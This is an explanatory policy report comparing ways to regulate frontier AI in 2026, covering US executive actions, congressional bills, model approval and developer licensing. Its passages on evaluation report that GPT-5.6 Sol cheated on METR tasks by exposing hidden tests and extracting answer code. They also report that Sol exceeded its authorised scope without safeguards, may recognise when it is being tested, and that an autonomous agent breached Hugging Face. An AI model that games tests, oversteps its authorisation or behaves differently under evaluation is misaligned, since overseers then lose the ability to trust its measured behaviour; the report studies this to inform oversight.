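The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that same month. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and relies on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

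The accord therefore mainly concerns the developer's controls, although auditors could hardly assess those without examining some models. Its value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether they publish anything. A company that missed the deadline would not be breaking a law.

### What the US government did about individual models in 2026

Well before the accord, the federal government had arranged to test models before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with the government in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to submit new models to CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

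In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and the US government began to pay closer attention. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directed several agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

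The order states that this part of it does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for government access. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who had lobbied against the draft, expected the arrangement to cover only large advances in cyber capability, not routine updates.

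Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. It directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer.

Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable to the public that week with more safeguards and restricted Mythos to selected users. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that the company understood officials to know of a way to get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

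On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos again, but his letter did not cover Fable (Gold, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*). Less than three weeks after the original directive, the department lifted its controls on both models. According to TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs*, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to impose a licence requirement again if the company broke its commitments.

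OpenAI's case was milder. The company had planned to launch GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June, but at the government's request it first released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

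The government's decisions about Anthropic were at first about a model, but they came to cover its users and the company's conduct as well. Officials allowed the version with fewer safeguards back first because they had accepted the people who would use it. They then allowed general release, partly because of promises about the company's future conduct. Nuclear regulators would find this reasoning familiar, since the danger of a technology depends on who controls it, but they would normally tell an applicant what it had to show before it applied.

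In August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claimed that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". News reports support the claim that the criteria were unspecified. The administration finished its voluntary framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that even the range of models it covered was unclear.

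"Regularly" is harder to justify. ARI's companion article names only two cases, both in June, and the government had cleared the models in both by early July. One was a binding order that made a company withdraw a released model, and the other was a request that a company accepted. A secret framework could hide further cases, and in December Hashim and colleagues still described model approval as the administration's current approach. The public record supports the narrower claim that the government has shown it can stop a release and that developers now have reason to ask before releasing a model.

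The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump, calls this a de facto licensing system. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that the president could secretly favour one company over another, and it wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its models, which made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the June directive was only about safety.

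Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* quotes Anthropic as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

### Proposals to license by stage

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a formal licence for companies developing sophisticated AI models, which would have to register with an independent oversight body. According to a summary from Blumenthal's office, the licence would depend on the company's programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The company would also register information about its models. The proposal is mostly for a developer licence, since the continuing conditions concern how the company works.

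Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that a government could license each of three stages: acquiring hardware, training a model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would need a second licence to train a frontier model there and a third to offer the finished model to customers.

Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator can examine only the company's plans, security and staff. At deployment it can test the model and ask how the company made it. Smith warns that licensing only deployment would come too late for some risks, because a foreign state could steal a model from a poorly protected computing cluster before the developer applied for a licence.

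He also describes simpler arrangements. A government could issue one licence before development begins, with conditions for every later stage. Or it could license only deployment, and refuse the licence if the company had trained the model unsafely. Refusal might deter other companies from doing the same, but it would not help if the model had already been stolen.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a campaign group, would create three licences:

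- A *training licence* for developers that want to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The applicant submits plans for reducing risk and for shutting down an unacceptably dangerous system.
- A *compute licence* for data centres and cloud providers able to perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The licensee tracks its hardware and checks who its customers are.
- An *application licence* for developers that build products on a licensed model. The applicant declares the product's purpose and sector, and the regulator automatically approves products that closely resemble ones it has already licensed.

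ControlAI's training licence is the closest to a nuclear site licence, because the regulator judges an organisation's plans before the hazard exists. The application licence covers a particular use, and might go to a company that had no part in training the model. ControlAI would also ban some capabilities outright, including systems that improve other AI systems. In its version for countries outside the United States, ControlAI adds that a regulator could take away a developer's licences and delete its systems.

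The proposal leaves a gap between the two licences. A developer could train a model under an approved plan and find that it was more capable than anyone expected. The regulator would have to catch this through monitoring under the training licence, because the application licence covers products built on the model.

### The bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare the three substantial proposals for frontier AI that members of Congress had by early December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

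Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to model approval. A developer would need permission before releasing each advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the checking. This would turn the informal practice of June into law.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

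The draft would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable, and require the developer to keep people in meaningful control of its research. Testing one finished model cannot establish compliance with these rules, because they govern the developer's conduct over time. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time at the present pace of development.

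Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act focuses more on the developer. Under the July version, as summarised by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a new Commerce official would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and receive registrations and incident reports. The official would also license the independent verifiers, but developers would register rather than be licensed. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

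The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It would not require permission in advance. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

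The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test that used an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

Senators have negotiated a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

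Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes licensing both AI companies and their high-risk systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, under which an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and a smaller one would apply to a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, after tests in isolated government facilities. She has not introduced the framework as a bill, and it doesn't yet define an "AI company".

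The three leading developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. In its blueprint, issued in June, OpenAI asks for mandatory testing by CAISI before the release of the most powerful models, and for independent audits. A law could require this testing without letting CAISI block a release, so mandatory testing is not quite model approval. The Decoder notes that such reviews would favour large companies that can afford them.

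ARI's blueprint would have government examiners look at both the model and the developer. They would check whether a developer follows its framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough. ARI supports combining model tests with developer inspections because a test can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while an inspection can show that the company never ran the test. In an emergency, the government could order a halt to development or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

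None of these proposals was law in early December. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for rules on frontier models but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Examines the model? | Examines the developer? | Permission or disclosure | Who checks |
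|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, in a Model Report | Yes, in a framework | Disclosure to the regulator | The developer; the AI Office can follow up |
| California SB 53 | Yes, in a report on each new frontier model | Yes, in a published framework | Disclosure | The developer; the attorney general enforces |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes, in reports | Yes | Registration and disclosure | The developer, under state oversight |
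| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly through the framework | Yes | Disclosure | Auditors, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 (early version) | Yes | Yes | Voluntary certification | Private bodies chosen by the state |
| California AB 1405 (early version) | No | No; it covers auditors | Enrolment of auditors | A state agency |
| White House accord | Indirectly | Yes | Voluntary audits | Internal and external auditors |
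| June 2026 executive order | Yes, for cyber capabilities | No | Voluntary early access | Federal agencies |
| June 2026 export controls | Yes | Partly, through Anthropic's commitments | Permission | Commerce Department |
| Blumenthal–Hawley plan (2023) | Information about it | Yes | Permission | An independent oversight body |
| Smith's licences by stage | Yes, at deployment | Yes, for hardware and training | Permission | A federal body |
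| ControlAI's training licence | No; it does not exist yet | Yes | Permission | A new regulator |
| ControlAI's application licence | Yes, for a stated use | Less directly | Permission, sometimes automatic | A new regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Less directly | Permission | Independent verifiers and a regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, including internal use | Yes | Mandatory tests, with power to block | Government evaluators |
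| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Registration and disclosure, with power to block | Licensed independent verifiers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not in advance | Its ability to shut systems down | Incident reports and shutdown orders | Homeland Security Department |
| Senate draft | Yes | Through a duty of care | Power to block | Federal government |
| National AI Charter framework | Yes, if high-risk | Yes | Permission for both | Congress or a new authority |
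| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes | Yes, through audits | Mandatory tests | CAISI and independent auditors |
| ARI's blueprint | Yes | Yes | Disclosure and inspection, with emergency halts | Government, perhaps joined by private verifiers |

Most of these laws and proposals examine both the model and the developer, but they differ more clearly in what requires permission. The enacted laws rely on disclosure for both. The US government's decisions to stop a release, and those the 2026 bills would allow, are usually about a particular model. Of the 2026 federal proposals, only Jayapal's framework would require a company to get permission to operate.

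Nuclear regulators require the operator to hold a licence but leave generic design approval voluntary. AI legislators have done nearly the reverse by concentrating on the product, even though some researchers argue for regulating the company instead. One likely reason is that a release is a public event that officials can delay, whereas judging a company's fitness takes months and no agency yet has that job.

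A permission that applies at release does not cover models that a developer uses only internally, so these models get the least supervision. An unreleased model was involved in the Hugging Face breach. The SAFE draft would require tests before internal use as well, while SB 53 requires only a summary of the risks.

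## Approving an AI model

Several of the 2026 bills would let officials block a dangerous model, so someone would have to decide which models are acceptable. A regulator that approved models would need to define what it had approved and for which uses. It would also need to decide what evidence to require, what counts as a pass, how long the approval lasts and which later changes require a new review.

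### Weights alone, or weights with their scaffolding

The simplest thing to approve is the file of weights. A regulator can compute a short code, called a hash, from the file, and the hash will almost certainly change if even one number in the file does. Reactor regulators have no check this exact and must inspect the plant itself, as they did at Vogtle.

But weights can do nothing without scaffolding. In September 2026 the ARC Prize foundation showed how much scaffolding can matter when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on finishing and on using few moves. People can solve all the games.

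ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, in results published the same day. The adapter uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories. These top scores came from different reasoning settings, but at the maximum setting Astra still scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter.

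Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with its own maker's tools. A customer choosing between models may prefer the Standard score. A regulator worried about a dangerous ability should prefer the adapter score, or a test with even stronger tools, because a person misusing the model would pick the best tools available. If the games measured such an ability and the law set an upper limit of 80 per cent, whether Astra passed would depend on the harness.

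The two are easy to mix up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many news stories, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. A regulator could make the same mistake when comparing a new model with one it approved the year before.

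OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol performed better with settings that retain its reasoning and compress its history. In one game, Sol solved all six levels with the settings on, while no frontier model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first. The settings did not change the weights, so a regulator that had approved only the weights would have had no reason to review the model again.

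The regulator could instead approve the whole package of weights, scaffolding and safeguards. It would then know what it had tested, but the package might change within a week. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that companies all along the distribution chain can alter a model's risks by *fine-tuning* it (training it a little further) or by building new scaffolding around it. They add that these changes make it harder to learn from experience. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, whereas if someone finds a flaw in one version of a model, a regulator has to work out which other versions share it.

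Safeguards cause a similar problem. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without OpenAI's production safeguards, and Astra never did. A regulator could not use that comparison unless it knew which safeguards were on when Astra was tested.

A reasonable compromise is to approve a specific set of weights for use within a stated *operating envelope*, much as a reactor approval assumes a range of site conditions. The envelope would list the tools the model may use, how long it may work without a person checking, and the safeguards that must stay on. The regulator would test the weights with the strongest scaffolding it could assemble within those limits. It would also test them with the safeguards off, to learn how much difference the safeguards make. OpenAI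 set some precedent for testing without safeguards when it gave METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one.

### Which models and which uses

An approval could cover a developer's internal use of a model, access for selected partners, access for all customers, or publication of the weights. Approval for one of these should not carry over to the next. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither, and anyone can remove the safeguards it supplied. The regulator would therefore have to judge published weights as if they had no safeguards.

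Approving a model only for certain purposes is harder. A regulator might accept a model for teaching chemistry but not for designing chemical weapons, yet users can ask for help with either in the same chat window. The restriction would work only as well as the safeguards that distinguish the two uses.

The law would also have to specify which models need approval. Toner and Fist, writing after a series of expert workshops in 2023, distinguished two meanings of "frontier AI". One covers models at the cutting edge, so the models included change as the technology advances. The other covers every model above some level of risk, so over time it includes models far behind the most advanced. They preferred the first because they mainly wanted governments to see what was coming. The second seems to suit approval better, since a model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after more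 advanced models appear, but the regulator would have more and more models to deal with.

Toner and Fist thought a threshold based on training computation was useful because it is easy to measure, but incomplete because developers would have a reason to arrange their accounts to stay under it. Toner and Fist compared this with American rules that make banks report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

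### What a regulator can know before training

A reactor's designers choose its dimensions and materials, and engineers know from physics and tests how these affect its behavior. They can calculate how hot the fuel would become if a pump stopped, and compare the answer with experiments or an older plant. The regulator can check the calculation years before construction begins, and the result should still hold if the builder follows the drawings.

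An AI developer chooses a model's structure, data and training method, but nobody chooses the individual weights. A training program adjusts them in many tiny steps until the model does better at the tasks it is trained on. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that even specialists who study the insides of models largely do not understand how the models work. An inspector therefore has no design drawings from which to calculate whether the finished model will be able to break into a bank's computer systems.

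Developers can roughly forecast a model's abilities. Toner and Fist observe that, for a given type of model, these correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in training. A regulator may therefore be able to predict that the next model will be better at programming than the last, but not whether it will cross a particular threshold. The first direct evidence comes when the developer can test a partly trained version.

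By the time a finished model comes up for approval, the hazard may already exist. Carpenter and Ezell see little risk that anyone will seize an experimental drug that has failed its trials and put it to another use, but a thief who copies a model's weights has a working model. They therefore ask whether approval should come before a large training run, or even before a company operates the data centre where it stores such models. Models have also caused incidents during training and testing, such as the Hugging Face breach. However, approval before training would be closer to a licence for the developer.

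### What counts as a pass

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how a pass mark can fail even when the evaluators know exactly which model they are testing. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would take, not how long the model runs.

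Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got three very different results depending on how it scored these attempts.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
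|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range that METR's tasks measure reliably |

The highest figure is nearly seven full working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The test provided little information about long tasks in any case, since The Decoder reports that only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

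If a law required special precautions for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual scoring but not under the other two. The usual scoring is cautious as a measure of how much honest work the model can do, but much less cautious for a safety regulator. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly, and breaking into a hidden test suite is itself a worrying skill.

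A regulator could reduce disputes by publishing, before any developer applies, which harness it will use, how much reasoning the model may do, how it will score cheating and how it will treat uncertainty. For a dangerous ability, comparing the limit with the upper end of the estimate would make sense. That rule is useless when the upper end is 11,400 hours, so the test will sometimes be inconclusive.

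METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. Nuclear inspectors also use this kind of expert judgement. But "not much worse than what is already available" is a weak legal standard, because a series of models could each pass while the danger steadily grew.

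Approval could also depend on a model's safeguards. If the standard required safeguards that nobody could ever defeat, every current model would probably fail. Anthropic raised a similar objection to the June order against Fable 5. A more practical standard would be based on how much skill and time an attacker needs, what the attack makes possible, and how quickly the developer would notice.

### Models that recognise a test

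All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way later as it does when tested. A model might behave better when it recognises a test, and Carpenter and Ezell cite research suggesting that training could encourage this. METR saw substantial signs that Sol could recognise its situation and reason about how METR had set up the evaluation.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something more serious. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to hide them. By this reasoning, Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's scope test could be very good news, or it could mean that the test no longer works.

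METR says evaluators cannot settle this through ordinary testing before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. An approval should therefore also draw on records of how the model behaved when staff used it for real work, and on its written reasoning where the developer has not trained the model to make that reasoning look good. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, but under a confidentiality agreement that would have let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator would need a legal right to see the records and to publish its decision.

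### How long a review can take

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leading model held it for about seven weeks.

Britain aims to assess a reactor design in two years. If the leading AI model changes every seven weeks, it would change about fifteen times in that period, and about thirty times in the 48 months of Britain's earlier timetable. These figures are rough because they treat the seven-week median as an average, and a new leader is sometimes only slightly better than the old one.

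The index score is another way to measure the delay. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise 28 points during a two-year review and 56 during a four-year one. By comparison, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored about 10 points more than o1-mini, which OpenAI released seven months earlier.

A reactor vendor can accept a long review because it hopes to sell the same design for decades. An AI model that waited two years would have almost no commercial value by the time it was approved for sale, so its developer would have little reason to apply. The developer might meanwhile use the model internally to build its successors. Even the 30 days of government access in the June 2026 executive order would use up more than half of a typical lead.

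A useful review would therefore have to finish within days or weeks. This would be possible only if the regulator had done much of the work beforehand, by agreeing the tests and the form of the safety case and by checking how the developer runs its own evaluations. The regulator could also allow more time for a model that seemed much more capable than earlier ones. Difficult scientific questions would still be difficult, so a regulator that cannot reach a conclusion in four weeks has to be free to refuse approval, or to allow only a limited release while it continues the review.

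### When an approval should expire or reopen

The danger from an approved model can change even though its weights, unlike a reactor vessel, do not wear out. It can rise if someone builds better scaffolding or discovers a way past the safeguards, and it can fall if, for instance, software companies repair the weaknesses the model is good at finding. Approving models for a fixed term of about a year would let the regulator reassess them regularly, but because the technology is moving so fast, the events that trigger an earlier review matter more.

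The regulator would also need a way to suspend an approval and restore it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a similar restoration, in which Fable 5 went back to customers on 1 July. Suspension could not withdraw a model whose weights had already been published, because people could keep using their copies.

Conditions that a developer must meet after approval need deadlines, with consequences for missing them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of these commitments. An AI model's approval could lapse if its developer did not submit the promised evidence on time.

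A regulator could sort changes to the model itself by their effect on safety, as reactor change control does. Three categories would probably be enough.

| Category | Test | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The change could not plausibly add a dangerous ability or weaken a safeguard | Rewording the model's standing instructions so that it gives shorter answers | Makes the change and keeps a record |
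| Notifiable | The model changes, but tests show it staying within the approved limits | An incremental successor with a similar design and training | Sends the results and waits a few days in case the regulator objects |
| Re-approval | The change goes outside the operating envelope, removes a required safeguard or greatly increases what the model can do | Retaining the model's reasoning between requests, when the regulator tested it without this feature | Waits for a new decision |

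The notifiable category has a loose precedent. METR based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on its earlier report on GPT-5. It judged the new model a low-risk incremental improvement, with no important changes to what the model could act on, its architecture or its training incentives. A regulator could check for the same kinds of change instead of assessing each release from scratch.

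The settings in the re-approval example tripled Sol's scores. A jump that large is a good reason to repeat the tests for hacking and other dangerous abilities, even though re-approval may look severe for a change of settings. The regulator would not need to repeat everything else.

Developers would have an incentive to call a change minor, just as an engineer at Hinkley Point C might choose a low category to save time. The regulator could require developers to run a short, fixed set of tests after every change and use the results to set the category. The tests should always compare the new model with the version that the regulator approved. Otherwise a developer could make twenty small changes, each harmless compared with the previous version, and end up with a model that nobody had assessed.

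### Why drug-style approval fits badly

Commentators who want approval for AI often mention the FDA. Carpenter, who has written a history of that agency, and Ezell define *approval regulation* as a system in which a company must test its product before going further, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. The definition requires both the tests and the power to refuse approval.

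They argue that several conditions let the FDA work this way. The agency can identify the product, usually a molecule, and the company behind it. It can tell that a trial is taking place, because the drug must be registered before people take it and because hospitals and research funders are involved. Unapproved drugs are also hard to sell on a large scale when insurers pay only for listed products.

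Above all, drug regulators mostly know what can go wrong. They have studied liver damage, for example, for decades, can measure it, and can estimate its probability from trials with many patients. AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophes from which to estimate the chance that a model will help cause one, and there may be possible harms that no one has thought of.

*Red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, helps only with the dangers those testers imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the stress tests that supervisors ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

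They also doubt that a regulator could enforce the rules. Bank supervisors collect hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter, and American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Nobody watches AI developers as closely. Companies that deploy someone else's model may lack the expertise or inside information to test it properly, and a developer could move to a country with weaker rules. But large training runs need a great deal of computing power, which data centre owners can notice, so the largest projects would be hard to hide.

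Carpenter and Ezell name enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles to approving AI models. But they explicitly do not claim that approval is impossible, mainly because of the history of drug regulation. Under the American law of 1906, the government could inspect and remove most medicines only after they were on sale. The United States introduced review before sale in the 1930s and began requiring proof that a drug works in 1962. Each step depended on better pharmacology and statistics, and sometimes on a crisis.

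On this account, registration, incident reports and disclosure rules could produce the knowledge that a later approval system would need. Toner and Fist had recommended much the same sequence, because in 2023 there was no agreed set of tests that a law could require. Governments and outside evaluators have much more practice now, although METR's trouble with Sol suggests that it is still hard for tests to keep up with the models. The main weakness of a gradual approach, which Carpenter and Ezell concede, is that society may be unable to recover and learn from the most severe failures.

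### The case for approval

The possibility of an unrecoverable failure is also the best argument for approving models in advance. Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions on dangerous AI, observe that governments usually act after a catastrophe. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Aviation could recover from that accident, but they doubt that a society could recover from losing control of a system more capable than people. The argument is less persuasive to anyone who thinks this outcome very unlikely, though the harm from a model that helped terrorists make a pathogen would also be hard to undo.

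Approval also changes what companies do before they apply. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a firm has a reason to test more when the regulator's standards are higher than its own. The firm also wants to stay on good terms with the regulator, because its future profits depend on products that still need approval. This should apply strongly to AI developers, whose newest models get the most attention and are replaced within months.

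Support for some kind of veto now extends beyond safety campaigners. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A power to halt deployment is weaker than an approval requirement because it works only if officials learn of the danger in time. Under an approval system, the developer has to bring them the evidence.

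### Constitutional limits in the United States

An American approval law would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Developers could argue that a model is a form of expression and that requiring approval before release is a *prior restraint*, a government ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume that classic prior restraints, such as orders not to publish an article, are unconstitutional.

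Much depends on whether a model is speech. The nearest case is that of Bernstein, who needed a government licence to export Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In the 1990s he persuaded a federal court that software could be speech. The appeal court did not extend this to object code, the version of a program that machines run and people do not normally read, and the case left no binding precedent.

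Mark and Scher reason that weights are like object code, since no one uses billions of numbers to explain an idea. Training algorithms are different, because researchers write, read and discuss them. An approval law would therefore be easier to defend under the First Amendment if it controlled the release of weights than if it stopped people from publishing methods. A developer could reply that a language model's whole function is to produce language. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects what people write with a model, and that listeners have rights as well as speakers. No court has yet had to decide how far those rights would protect the model itself.

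Even if the First Amendment applies, they expect courts to allow approval as an *administrative* prior restraint, which is a licensing procedure with safeguards for the applicant. Clear criteria, a short deadline and a prompt appeal would strengthen the government's position. The draft that senators were negotiating in September would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court, according to Stan, although the senators had not settled how much power the government would have.

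The Constitution also requires the government to follow a fair procedure before taking away something a person is legally entitled to. Mark and Scher think this is a small problem for approval, provided that the law specifies what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. A company that has only applied may have no such entitlement, but one whose approved model is already on sale has a much better claim to notice and a hearing. The June order came with no visible notice or hearing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Anthropic had to cut off access late on a Friday.

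Legal authority and speed may be bigger obstacles to an approval system than free speech. Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency decision of great economic and political importance, so an agency could not safely base an approval system on an older law. The Commerce Department relied on export controls against Anthropic, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the first known use of those powers for such a purpose.

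A new statute would solve that problem, but American agencies would still be slow to write detailed rules, which Mark and Scher consider the largest obstacle to approval. If Congress fixed the tests in the law itself, they could be out of date before the first application. Congress could instead set the purpose and the rights of applicants and let the agency revise its tests quickly, but it would have to word that power carefully enough to withstand a court challenge.

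## Licensing an AI developer

An approval covers one version of a model and may be out of date within weeks. The company behind the model changes more slowly, so a government might regulate the company instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a detailed case for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, written before Ball joined the White House science office. Their proposal concerns a law's *trigger* (the fact that brings someone under it) and the general direction of its rules. They do not recommend licensing developers.

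### Why the rules might follow the company

Most frontier AI laws use the amount of computation in training as a trigger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this once suited regulators because the amount gave a rough forecast of a model's abilities, and because large training runs needed scarce chips and energy, which governments could track.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the link between training compute and ability has weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Such a model does better with more time to think, so part of its ability comes from computing power used after training. The much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Yet it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a California bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The governor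 vetoed the bill that September.

The same threshold will also cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

Training computation is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a run that failed, or let a model keep learning after release. A law has to specify which of this computation counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out repeated work and abandoned branches would let developers hide substantial parts of their development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves,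 with no independent technical check.

A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability. But researchers disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. These abilities are also likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. And developers would have a reason not to look for them, since finding one would make the law apply.

Some serious risks are not properties of a model, and this is the point that matters most for licensing. A foreign state might steal an algorithmic secret, a method that makes training far more effective, and use it to build its own models. An employee whom the company failed to vet might sabotage its safety systems. Managers might quietly abolish an internal check. A company might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, and the danger would then depend partly on the staff, strategies and other software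 involved.

Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks secret biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Tests of each model alone might miss the danger of connecting them.

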